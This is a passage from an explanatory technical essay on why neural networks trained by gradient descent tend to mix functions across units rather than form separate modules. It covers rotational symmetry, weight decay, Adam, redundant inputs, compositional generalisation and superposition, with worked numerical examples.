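$$W = V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

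Here $W$ holds the weights into the units and $V$ the weights out of them. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees gives the evenly mixed solution from before, apart from scale and a sign:

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = W^\top$$

Unit 1 now carries $(t+m)/\sqrt2$ and unit 2 carries $(m-t)/\sqrt2$, and the outgoing weights undo the rotation. In both networks $VW$ is the identity, so both copy their inputs perfectly.

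| | Separate | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Mean squared error on A and on B after removing unit 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last row follows from what each output loses when a unit is deleted. In the separate network, A loses all of $t$, which has a mean square of 1. In the rotated network, each output loses $(t+m)/2$, which has a mean square of 0.5. The two networks therefore respond differently to deleting a unit, even though they have the same loss and the same sum of squared weights.

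The sum of squared weights matters because designers often add it to the loss as a penalty, which they call weight decay or an L2 penalty. Its indifference to rotation is general. If $Q$ is any rotation of the hidden activity, then $QW$ and $VQ^\top$ give the same outputs as $W$ and $V$, since $VQ^\top QW = VW$. The penalty on the rotated incoming weights is

$$\|QW\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top Q^\top Q W) = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = \|W\|^2$$

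and the same holds for $V$. In other words, the penalty adds up the squared lengths of the columns of $W$, and a rotation does not change lengths.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, conclude from this symmetry that mixing does not increase an L2 penalty, and that the penalty should not produce modules. They tested this prediction on networks that had to learn four unrelated functions, each of a single input. An L2 penalty left the wiring without modules. The penalty also gave dense, mixed wiring in a simpler linear network that copied four inputs through 32 units.

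The sum of absolute weights (the L1 penalty) does favour the separate solution in the table. But in the same copying test, training with this penalty produced wiring that was sparse but not modular. A lower penalty at the separate solution evidently does not ensure that training reaches it.

Without any penalty, a linear network has even more freedom. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) explains that inserting any invertible map $G$ together with its inverse between two layers leaves the outputs unchanged. An L2 penalty removes part of this freedom. For example, it disfavours the skewed weather solution, with $h_1 = t+m$ and $h_2 = m$, because the squared weights sum to 6 instead of 4. The penalty still allows rotations, and *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* (2023) shows that linear networks keep rotational symmetries of this kind. In the copying example, weight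 decay therefore favours perpendicular subspaces for the two functions, but not separate units.

The same symmetry occurs inside transformers. An attention head, the component that determines how much each position in a text draws on each other position, computes a "query" and a "key" for every position with two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that the head's scores depend on these matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Applying the same rotation to both matrices therefore leaves every score unchanged, provided the head has no extra terms, such as biases, that break the symmetry.

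### Repairing the output without repairing the boundary

The loss is constant along these rotations, so its slope in their direction is zero. Gradient descent corrects errors in the output, but the correction does not necessarily restore the boundary between the functions.

Suppose the separate weather network is perfect except that the cross-connection from unit 1 to output B is 0.03, which makes output B off by $0.03\,t$. Gradient descent can reduce this error by lowering the cross-connection or by lowering the weight from temperature to unit 2, which starts at zero and also affects output B. The loss has the same slope, 0.03, for both weights, so they fall together until their contributions cancel, with the cross-connection at about 0.015 and the other weight at about −0.015. Output B is exact again, but temperature now reaches it through both units. Removing unit 1 would therefore ruin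 output A and also slightly disturb output B.

### The odds of a separate solution

Mixed solutions far outnumber separate ones. In the two-unit network, one angle describes every rotation. After a rotation by $\theta$, removing unit 1 leaves an error of $\cos^2\theta$ on A and $\sin^2\theta$ on B. The functions are perfectly separate only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Within 5 degrees of these angles, the smaller error is below 0.01, and if we count those solutions as separate too, they cover about 11% of the circle.

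The share of orientations that keep the functions separate shrinks rapidly as the network grows. A rotation of $n$ units has $n(n-1)/2$ independent angles, which is 496 for 32 units. Suppose each of four functions has its own eight units. Rotations within a group of eight don't mix the functions, and they account for 4 × 28 = 112 angles. The other 384 must all take suitable values. Even if half of each angle's range were acceptable and the angles were independent, the share of acceptable orientations would be $2^{-384}$, or about $10^{-116}$. There are about $10^{17}$ ways to assign 32 units to four groups of eight, but counting all of them raises the share only to about $10^{-99}$. The angles aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

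Qian and colleagues likewise describe modular solutions as exponentially rare. Bird (2025) similarly argues in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* that activity in general is very unlikely to align with the axes of the units by chance, because in a space with many dimensions, far more orientations don't line up with those axes than do.

Gradient descent does not pick solutions at random, so the rarity of separate solutions would not be enough to explain why it doesn't prefer them. Singh trained factored linear models, with the same form $VW$ as the weather network, to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (that is, with three independent directions) from incomplete measurements. Infinitely many matrices fitted the measurements, including many of much higher rank, but gradient descent from small starting weights came fairly close to the right one. It tends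 to find low-rank solutions because large components grow faster than small ones and so fit the data first.

That preference concerns the product $VW$, though, and rotating the units leaves the product unchanged. Singh calls an optimiser (a rule for turning slopes into steps) *equivariant* if rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run. Gradient descent is equivariant, even with weight decay or momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. If the starting weights of each layer come from one normal distribution centred on zero, every rotated copy of a starting point is as likely as the original, so every orientation of the final solution is equally likely too. For these networks, the probability of ending with separate units is the share of orientations in which the units are separate.

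### Dense starting weights and small movements

Connections usually start at random nonzero values, so from the first step each unit receives every input and feeds every output, and its update includes all the errors. Qian and colleagues note that to become modular, a network has to undo this initial mixing.

In very wide networks, training may hardly change that starting point. Suppose an output is the sum

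$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n v_j h_j$$

with all the $v_j$ and $h_j$ of size about 1. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the output at a moderate size as the number of units grows. To raise $y$ by 1, it is enough to change each $v_j$ by $h_j/\sqrt n$, because the $n$ small contributions add up to 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01. A cross-connection that started at 0.8 will still be about 0.8 at the end, so nearly every unit goes on feeding both functions.

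This depends on the scale of the starting weights. If they are close to zero, training has to build up most of their final size, so it has more opportunity to form structure. But in a linear network, smaller starting weights still don't favour separate units, because the argument about rotations holds at any scale.

Having enough units to represent each feature separately doesn't prevent a unit from taking on several features either. Lecomte and colleagues studied simplified networks with at least as many units as features, so each feature could have had a direction perpendicular to all the others. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they showed that random starting weights can steer several features towards the same unit, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparsity can keep them there. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes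 the result as a constant fraction of such collisions, even when units outnumber features.

Features often share a unit by chance, even when there are enough units for each to have its own. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 100 units at random, about 37 units would get none and about 26 would get two or more. With 1,000 units, about five pairs of features would still share a unit. In such a network, the sharing is an accident of the starting weights and isn't needed to represent all the features.

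### What nonlinear units change

Nonlinear functions break the rotational symmetry. Suppose the outputs should be $\max(t,0)$ and $\max(m,0)$, and each unit applies ReLU. The separate network computes this exactly, but the rotated network doesn't. When $t=1$ and $m=-1$, its unit 1 receives 0 and its unit 2 receives −1.41. Both units output zero, so output A is 0 when it should be 1. With only two units, the separate solution is the only exact one, apart from swapping or rescaling the units. Because mixing the functions causes errors here, gradient descent can favor separating them.

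The advantage of separation depends on the task and the number of units. Four ReLU units can copy $t$ and $m$, since any number $x$ equals $\max(x,0) - \max(-x,0)$. One pair of units can carry $t$ and the other $m$, or the pairs can carry $(t+m)/\sqrt2$ and $(m-t)/\sqrt2$, with the same loss and the same sum of squared weights. There is then no preference for separation, even though the units are nonlinear. In the networks of Qian and colleagues, the units were also nonlinear, and each function depended on a single input, much as $\max(t,0)$ does. Yet training found mixed solutions, so 32 units in each of three hidden layers evidently left enough room for them.

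The shape of the nonlinear function also matters. Qian and colleagues note that $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small, so a tanh layer with weak activity is nearly linear and nearly keeps its rotational symmetry. This may partly explain why Saha and colleagues found separate units with softplus and none with tanh, but confirming it would require measuring how strong the activity was.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) directly tested whether nonlinear functions pull activity towards particular directions. It used small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Bird removed other likely sources of preferred directions by using gradient descent with momentum, normally distributed starting weights and no penalty. He applied tanh along directions he had chosen, which generally differed from the units' axes. One network had 24 units and 48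 such directions.

One test for alignment was to turn a narrow cone through the activity space and count how much of the activity fell inside it. After training, the activity gathered around the chosen directions, even when those directions didn't line up with the units. The measured layer had no nonlinear function of its own before it, so the alignment must have come from the learned weights.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations*, Bird compared ordinary tanh with a version that has no preferred directions:

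$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \tanh(\|\mathbf{x}\|)\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

The rotation-symmetric version of tanh shortens the whole activity vector without changing its direction, so rotating the vector before or after applying the function gives the same result. Activity tended to stay spread out with this version, whereas with ordinary tanh it tended to collect in clusters arranged around the axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such functions don't single out any direction, and therefore don't single out any unit.

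These experiments are good evidence that the nonlinear function gives some directions a special role. They are much weaker evidence that parts of the network have separate functions, because activity can lie along one unit's axis while two outputs both depend on that unit. Bird did find units that responded to single recognisable concepts, but he cautions that overall alignment only suggests that units respond this way. Establishing it requires checking particular concepts against particular units.

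### Weight decay with nonlinear units

With ReLU units, weight decay is no longer neutral, and in theory it favours sharing. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change its contribution to the network's output. Weight decay therefore balances the two sets of weights to minimise their sum of squares, which happens when they have the same length. At that balance, a unit with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{v}$ adds $2\|\mathbf{w}\|\|\mathbf{v}\|$ to the network's sum of squared weights.

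Suppose outputs A and B both need $\max(t,0)$. With a separate unit for each output, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 per unit, or 4 in total. One shared unit with equal outgoing weights to A and B reduces the total to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. Gradient descent with weight decay therefore favors merging the two functions in this case, even if there are plenty of spare units.

Shenouda and colleagues show more generally that weight decay encourages solutions in which every unit contributes to every output, over solutions in which different outputs use separate sets of units. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) finds that training one network on several outputs with weight decay can produce very different functions from training a network for each output, and its results don't depend on the tasks being similar. Both works describe the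 best solutions under weight decay, which gradient descent may not reach.

Lange and colleagues expected weight decay to have little effect on modularity, because rotations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. But when they trained small ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits under a range of penalties, the modularity score rose with weight decay. This seems at first to suggest that gradient descent with weight decay does prefer separate solutions.

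So the rotation argument does not correctly predict that score in nonlinear networks. But the score measures how neatly units fall into groups with similar behaviour, and each group may still help recognise all ten digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the score most, mainly by making the units in a group near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues also say it isn't obvious whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Qian and colleagues, whose networks had four known functions to separate and stayed mixed under an L2 penalty.

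### Optimisers that scale each weight separately

Few large networks are trained with plain gradient descent. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Adam as the dominant optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's slopes, so weights with small slopes still take large steps.

Adam scales each weight's step separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry even in a linear network. If two weights have loss slopes of 1 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, in the proportion (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the slopes to about 0.78 and −0.64, so Adam moves the rotated weights in the proportion (1, −1). In the original axes, this step is (1.41, 0), so only the first weight moves. Plain gradient descent would move the first weight ten times as far as the second, whichever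 axes were used.

Singh measured the effect in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. He trained pairs of networks that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys inside each attention head. Under plain gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales steps along directions taken from the gradient matrix as a whole, preserves this rotational symmetry.

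Adam's results depend on which directions the units represent, but this dependence is not a preference for separate functions. Singh measured the rank and accuracy of the solutions and did not remove units to test their functions. In the matrix experiment, Adam spread its solution over more directions than a variant that uses one common scale for all weights, with an effective rank of 14.5 against 5.4. Another variant restored the rotational symmetry but kept some differences in scale between weights. It closed only about 30% of the gap in accuracy, so most of the gap came from the unequal scaling.

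That scaling can also speed up mixing. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1 moved the cross-connection by 0.03. Adam's first step would move it by about 0.1, even if the correlation were only 0.003. Later steps shrink if the slope keeps changing sign, as it does when the correlation is due only to chance. If the correlation is weak but steady, the cross-connection at first grows about as fast as the connections the function needs.

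## Why do functions learned from the same data become coupled?

Suppose a designer wants a network to report the colour of a picture. The network has two inputs: $c$, which is 1 for yellow and −1 for red, and $s$, which is 1 for a moon and −1 for a heart. The output should depend only on $c$, but every training picture shows either a yellow moon or a red heart, so the two inputs are always equal.

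Let the output be $\hat y = w_1 c + w_2 s$, with both weights starting at zero, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. The slopes for the two weights are $\langle e\,c\rangle$ and $\langle e\,s\rangle$, where $e$ is the output's error. Since $c = s$ in every training picture, the slopes are equal and the weights rise together. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights go to 0.1, then to 0.18, and level off at 0.5, where their sum is 1 and the error is zero on every training picture. Given a yellow heart, the trained network computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, halfway between yellow and red.

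Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training pictures. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Gradient descent would reach the intended weights of 1 and 0 only if the first weight started exactly 1 above the second.

### The steepest direction uses every input that helps

*Gradient Descent Resists Compositionality* (2020) is an early statement of the general problem. Compositionality here means the ability to handle new combinations of familiar components, such as "yellow" and "heart". Li (2021) restates the argument in *Concepts, Properties and an Approach for Compositional Generalization*. Because the gradient points in the steepest direction, training uses all the available input information, including redundant information.

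The colour network shows why the steepest direction includes both inputs. A step of length 0.1 along $w_1$ alone raises the output for a yellow moon by 0.1. A step of the same length split equally between the two weights moves each by 0.071 and raises the output by 0.141. The mixed solution also has a smaller sum of squared weights, 0.5 against 1, so weight decay would favour it.

Larger inputs supply a larger share of the output. If the shape input had the values 3 and −3, its slope would be three times that of the colour input, and the colour weight would end at 0.1 and the shape weight at 0.3. Shape would then supply 0.9 of the output and colour 0.1. In general, perfectly redundant inputs contribute to the output in proportion to the squares of their sizes.

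Now suppose the network has a second output, which should report the shape, and a hidden layer between its inputs and outputs. On the training pictures, both outputs need the same values. If the starting weights are very small, training builds a single direction in the hidden activity, proportional to $c + s$, and connects it to both outputs. Both functions then depend entirely on that direction, so removing it ruins both, and no linear map can separate them.

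### Inputs that disagree now and then

Li adds that the effect appears mainly early in training, and that it is not prominent when only one solution exists, as in a linear model. We can check both points by letting colour and shape agree in 95% of the pictures, which gives them a correlation of 0.9. The only weights with the lowest loss are now the intended ones, 1 and 0. For small steps, the weight on shape follows

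$$w_2(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-0.1t} - e^{-1.9t}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The sum of the two weights approaches its correct value 19 times as fast as their difference does, because the pictures that could correct the difference are rare. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight on shape climbs to 0.40 after about 160 steps and takes until about step 2,300 to fall below 0.05. A designer who stopped training early would get a coupled network, although gradient descent was on its way to a separate one.

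A larger nonlinear network may never complete the correction. It can fit the few yellow hearts with other units, and then no error remains to reduce the weight on shape.

Li describes the surplus in terms of information. A hidden value that records only colour carries 1 bit. When colour and shape agree in 95% of examples, an equal mixture of the two takes the values 1, 0 and −1 and carries about 1.24 bits, so a penalty on information can remove the shape. When they always agree, both versions carry 1 bit and the penalty can't favour either. The random choice of examples in each training step has a similar but weaker effect, mainly late in training. Li says that networks occasionally learn the intended components without further help.

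The property that Li wants is conditional independence. A fork in someone's left hand makes a knife in the right hand more likely. But once we see a spoon in the right hand, the left hand tells us nothing more about it. For inputs $X_1, \dots, X_K$ and matching outputs $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, the requirement is

$$P(Y_i \mid X_1,\dots,X_K,\; Y_j \text{ for all } j\neq i) = P(Y_i \mid X_i)$$

If a network meets this condition, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities $P(Y_i \mid X_i)$. Training on yellow moons and red hearts makes each factor high, so the answer "yellow, heart" is also probable, even if that combination never occurred in training. In *The Spurious Composition Problem*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues measure how far a network departs from the condition by how much information the representation of one component contains about the components that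 occur with it. They present the condition as necessary and sufficient for generalising to new combinations.

### A family of datasets with two routes to the answer

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, calculated what gradient descent does with redundant inputs across a family of datasets. They modelled the family on SCAN and on a later version in which an agent moves about a grid and has to reach an object. The agent's input gives the object's size, shape and colour, each coded as 1 or −1, and its position.

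Size, shape and colour are reusable features, because each value occurs in many objects. Position is item-specific. It has one input for every object, which is $r$ when that object is the target and 0 otherwise. Jarvis and colleagues call the two kinds compositional and non-compositional. The outputs are also of both kinds. Some copy a reusable feature, for example by indicating a left turn for large objects and a right turn for small ones, and others represent a memorised route to one particular object.

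Four more numbers define a dataset. It has $n_x$ binary features and $2^{n_x}$ objects, one for each combination of feature values. The reusable outputs copy $n_y$ of these features. The inputs contain $k_x$ complete sets of tags, and the outputs contain $k_y$.

A dataset with three binary features, three sets of input tags, one set of output tags, a scale of $r=1$, and size as the only reusable output has eight objects, 3 + 24 = 27 inputs and 1 + 8 = 9 outputs. The network can compute size from the size input. It can also ignore that input and use the tags as a lookup table, with positive weights for the tags of the four large objects and negative weights for those of the four small ones. Both methods give the correct size for all eight objects, and so does any blend of them.

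### How fast each pattern grows

Jarvis and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer, starting from small random weights. An exact solution from earlier work describes the whole course of training for such networks. It breaks the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs. The network learns each mode independently of the others.

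A mode passes through one weight $a$ into the hidden layer and one weight $b$ out of it, so its size in the network is $\pi = ab$. The slope for each of these weights contains the other as a factor. If the two are equal, the size grows at the rate $2\pi(\lambda - \delta\pi)/\tau$, which gives the learning curve

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{\lambda}{\delta\,\pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

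Here $\pi_0$ is the mode's initial size, $t$ is the training time, and $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The strength $\lambda$, a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix, measures how closely the mode's input and output patterns go together in the data. The quantity $\delta$ measures how much the inputs vary along the input pattern. A mode first grows exponentially, at a speed set by $\lambda$, and then levels off at $\lambda/\delta$.

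In the worked case, the modes come in three kinds. The times in the table assume a starting size of 0.001.

| What the mode distinguishes | Number of modes | Strength $\lambda$ | Final size $\lambda/\delta$ | Half grown at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large from small objects (the reusable output) | 1 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 2.7 $\tau$ |
| Shapes and colours (needed only for the routes) | 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 6.9 $\tau$ |
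| Objects, beyond their binary features | 5 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 14.7 $\tau$ |

The strengths come from the formulas of Jarvis and colleagues. For the first mode,

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\sqrt{(k_x r^2 + 2^{n_x})(k_y r^2 + 2^{n_x})}}{2^{n_x}} = \frac{\sqrt{11 \times 9}}{8} \approx 1.24$$

and the other two are $\sqrt{11}/8$ and $\sqrt{3}/8$. The first mode is the strongest because the size of an object helps to predict both kinds of output.

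Its input pattern contains both kinds of feature, for the same reason that the colour network used the shape. The size input is either 1 or −1. Each set of tags supplies the same signal, but spread over eight inputs of which only one is on at a time, so its magnitude along its own direction is only $1/\sqrt 8$. Each signal's share of the pattern's squared weight is proportional to its magnitude squared, which is 1 for the size input and 1/8 for each of the three sets of tags. The tags therefore hold 3/11 (27%) of the squared weight, and the size input holds 8/11. Similarly, the route outputs hold 1/9 of the squared weight in the output pattern.

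### A dense network cannot keep the tags out

A dense network here is one in which every input can reach every output through one shared hidden layer. Jarvis and colleagues call the learned mapping systematic if the reusable outputs depend only on the reusable inputs and those inputs do not affect the item-specific outputs. They prove that a dense linear network never learns a systematic mapping on any dataset in the family. A single mode produces the reusable outputs, and throughout training it also depends on the item-specific inputs and contributes to the item-specific outputs.

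After training in the worked case, 8/11 of the size output comes from the size input and 3/11 from the tags. Blanking out the tags lowers the output for a large object from 1 to about 0.73, and replacing them with a small object's tags lowers it to 8/11 − 3/11, or about 0.45. Both outputs still have the right sign. But if the tags had a scale of 2, they would supply 12/20 of the output, and a large object with a small object's tags would get −0.2 and be classified as small.

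The tags also make the network less accurate on objects it has never seen. If we leave one of the eight objects out of training, its tags receive no updates and contribute almost nothing. The network's size output for that object has the correct sign, but its magnitude is 0.625 instead of 1.

Jarvis and colleagues explain the difference by rank, the number of independent patterns in the data. The full dataset has rank 8, so a network has to see all eight objects to learn the complete mapping. The reusable part alone has rank 3, so three objects are enough if no two of them are opposite in all three features. Three different objects picked at random meet this condition 57% of the time. If a network learned the reusable part in isolation, four random objects, half of the dataset, would be enough 91% of the time, and five would always be enough.

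They also trained linear networks on three of the eight objects and tested them on the other five. With only reusable features, the networks generalised. With only tags, the test error did not fall. With both, the networks did poorly even on the reusable outputs. This failure also occurred when the inputs included tags but every output was reusable.

Learning rules other than gradient descent also lead to this result. Jarvis and colleagues simulated four, mostly variants of Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The speeds differed, but every rule learned the same modes and settled on the same mapping. The mixing here therefore comes from correlations in the data, and replacing gradient descent with one of these rules would not remove it.

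The functions are coupled through what they depend on in the input, which an ablation could easily miss. In the trained network, the modes occupy perpendicular directions of the hidden layer. Removing the first mode eliminates the size output but only an eighth of the route outputs' total squared value. Removing the other seven modes leaves the size output exact and eliminates the remaining seven eighths of the route outputs' total squared value. An engineer would call this a good double dissociation, even though 27% of the size function's evidence still comes from name tags.

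### Splitting the outputs, then the inputs

A designer who knows about the two kinds of output can give each its own hidden layer, with both layers still receiving all the inputs. Jarvis and colleagues show that the reusable outputs then share no mode with the item-specific ones, and progress on one no longer implies progress on the other. The split also rules out cross-connections between the two functions.

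The tags remain among the inputs, however, and the size module still uses them. In the worked case, its mode has a strength of 1.17 instead of 1.24, but its input pattern is unchanged. The size output still gets 8/11 of its value from the size input and 3/11 from the tags. After training, the split network computes exactly the same function as the dense one, so splitting improves only the course of learning and the hidden layers.

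The equations in the appendix of Jarvis and colleagues show that reusable inputs still influence item-specific outputs after the split, through modes that the size output doesn't use. This contradicts the stronger claim in their main text that the split removes this influence.

Even this gain requires an exact split. If a single set of route outputs stays with the reusable outputs, that module behaves like a dense network again. The split also leaves the route module without the fast-growing first mode, so it has to learn to tell large from small by itself, at a strength of 0.41.

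The mapping is systematic only when the split is complete, with one module connecting reusable inputs to reusable outputs and the other connecting tags to routes. The size output then has a weight of exactly 1 on the size input, and no path connects the tags to it. The first module's problem has rank 3, so three suitable objects are enough for it to generalise to all eight.

The complete split is almost guaranteed to succeed, because the designer has deleted every connection that could cause mixing. The failures are more informative, because they show that even a module with a single function learns to use whatever else in its input predicts the answer. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many red things in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module learns the logo along with the colour. If its output often leads to the label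 "car", it also learns to detect features of cars, which does not help it find a red ball.

### Three handwritten digits

To test the theory beyond linear networks, Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten MNIST digits side by side to form numbers from 0 to 999. The networks had to produce two kinds of label. One has 30 outputs, ten for each digit, so that each digit is labeled separately. The other has 1,000 outputs, one for each number, so nothing learned about 417 carries over to 418.

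They compared two convolutional networks, a standard type for images, with ReLU units. The dense network computed both kinds of label from shared layers. The split network had two parallel sets of layers, one for each kind of label, and each set had half as many filters (small pattern detectors) as the dense network. They trained both networks by stochastic gradient descent without penalties or momentum and averaged the errors over ten runs.

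In the dense network, the training error on the digits could not settle until the error on the whole numbers was low. At first the two networks did equally well on the digits of new images. Later the dense network fell far behind, while the split network kept its test error near zero. Neither network generalised on the whole-number labels, as expected, since few of the test numbers would have occurred in training.

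The two halves of the split network share no weights, so its digit half learns as it would alone. The experiment therefore measures how sharing layers with a memorisation task affects digit recognition, and the harm was large. Jarvis and colleagues multiplied the whole-number labels by 10 to help the network learn them, which gives errors on those labels more influence on the shared layers, but they report the same effects over a wide range of scales.

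Separation hurt performance here too. The whole-number half of the split network never fitted its training data, and its error levelled off at about 0.4 of the starting value however long training lasted. In the dense network, the shared layers had helped with this task. The split network's smaller number of filters could explain part of the gap between the two.

This experiment split only the outputs, since both halves saw the whole image. In the linear theory, such a split doesn't change the final mapping, but in the digit experiment it removed nearly all of the damage. One likely reason is that the image has no input features that directly identify whole numbers. Those features have to form in the hidden layers, and the digit half had no need to form them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shared layers couple functions in a nonlinear network, but it doesn't test whether redundant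 inputs make an output split ineffective in such a network.

### How far the result reaches

The proofs cover linear networks with enough hidden units for every mode, trained on one family of datasets. Jarvis and colleagues note that rotating each block of inputs or outputs separately doesn't change the strengths of the modes, so the results also hold when the reusable outputs are scrambled versions of the reusable inputs.

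A bigger limitation is that the theorem only says that the influence of the tags is greater than zero. Its size depends on the dataset. The tags supply

$$\frac{k_x r^2}{k_x r^2 + 2^{n_x}}$$

of a reusable output. With three sets of tags at a scale of 1, this is 27% for eight objects. For ten binary features and 1,024 objects it is 0.3%. Each tag is then active in only one example out of 1,024, while every example trains the reusable weights. A designer could often ignore an influence of this size. The tags matter when they are few, large or repeated in many copies, or when the training set contains few objects.

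Ren and Sutherland are more optimistic about gradient descent in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*. They show that compositional mappings are the simplest one-to-one mappings, measured by the length of the shortest code that describes them, and argue that gradient descent usually favours simple mappings. This would partly explain why some networks handle new combinations without special measures.

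The two results use different notions of simplicity. In the worked case of Jarvis and colleagues, the separate solution for the size output has one nonzero weight and is much easier to describe. The mixed solution has 25 nonzero weights, with 8/11 on the size input and 1/11 or −1/11 on each of the 24 tags. But its squared weights sum to 0.73, while those of the separate solution sum to 1. A linear network trained from small weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so it learns the mixed one. It is an open question how often short descriptions and small weights coincide in large nonlinear networks.

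The complete split also requires the designer to know beforehand which inputs belong to which function. Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find the right division by itself. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) replaces the complete split with two requirements. The network's structure must match the true hierarchy of components in the task, and each component must carry enough information, without redundancy, on the training data. The second requirement allows a module to receive redundant inputs if training makes it discard them, but the first still requires someone to know the components.

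Training data alone can't always supply that knowledge. If every moon is yellow and every heart is red, a network that uses only shape fits the data as well as one that uses colour, so you can't tell from the data that colour is the feature that matters. In his earlier report, Li argues that components are partly a human choice. People treat red, green and blue as primary colours because human eyes have three types of colour-sensitive protein, and an animal with four types might have four primaries. The right division can also depend on where the network will be used. Jarvis and colleagues point out that a module for recognising Ferraris by their logo is useful if every later image contains a Ferrari.

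## When does sharing units work better than keeping them separate?

Sharing units works better when a network has too few units for all its features and the features rarely occur together. It also works better when several tasks need the same computation. Features can also end up on one unit by accident, which brings no benefit. Gradient descent sometimes gives a function its own units even if training isn't designed to separate functions, mainly when the starting weights are unequal or when some parts of the network have no connections between them.

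### Two features on one unit

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. Suppose that there are two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each equals 1 in a random 1% of inputs, independently of the other, and 0 in the rest. The network has one unit for both. It can store them with opposite signs, as $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the next layer can read them back with

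$$\hat f_1 = \max(h, 0), \qquad \hat f_2 = \max(-h, 0)$$

If only the first feature is active, $h$ is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, $h$ is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The method fails only when both are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. In that case $h$ is 0, so both features seem absent.

The unit could instead represent $f_1$ alone, but it would then miss $f_2$ every time $f_2$ is active, which is once in 100 inputs. The expected squared error is 0.01 for the dedicated unit and 0.0002 for the shared one, which gets both features wrong when it fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the general errors as $p$ for a dedicated unit and $2p^2$ for a shared one, where $p$ is the probability that each feature is active. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half.

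Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, with some interference between them. A linear map could undo the mixing in the rotated weather network, but not here. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ from $h$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, whereas the ReLU reading explains 99%, so the linear maps of Saha and colleagues would fail to separate these two functions. A designer who knew the arrangement could still remove $f_1$ alone by setting every positive value of $h$ to zero, but deleting the unit removes both features.

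The result depends on how often the features occur together. If both are active in a fraction $q$ of inputs, the shared unit's error is $2q$. Sharing then works better as long as fewer than half of the inputs with one feature also have the other. If the features never occur together, the shared unit makes no errors, so gradient descent cannot lower the loss by separating them.

Whether sharing is better also depends on how much each feature matters. Suppose errors on $f_2$ count only $c$ times as much as errors on $f_1$. The expected loss is $p^2(1+c)$ for the shared unit and $cp$ for the dedicated one, so sharing is better only if $p$ is below $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 0.01$ and $p = 0.01$, the two options are about equal. If $f_2$ were slightly less important, it wouldn't be worth storing, because it would disturb $f_1$ too often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar practical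 conclusion, that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

### What small trained networks do

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small autoencoders that compress a list of features $f$ into fewer numbers, $Wf$, and rebuild it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$. They varied how rare and how important the features were. Training gave some features a dimension of their own, stored others in shared dimensions and dropped the rest.

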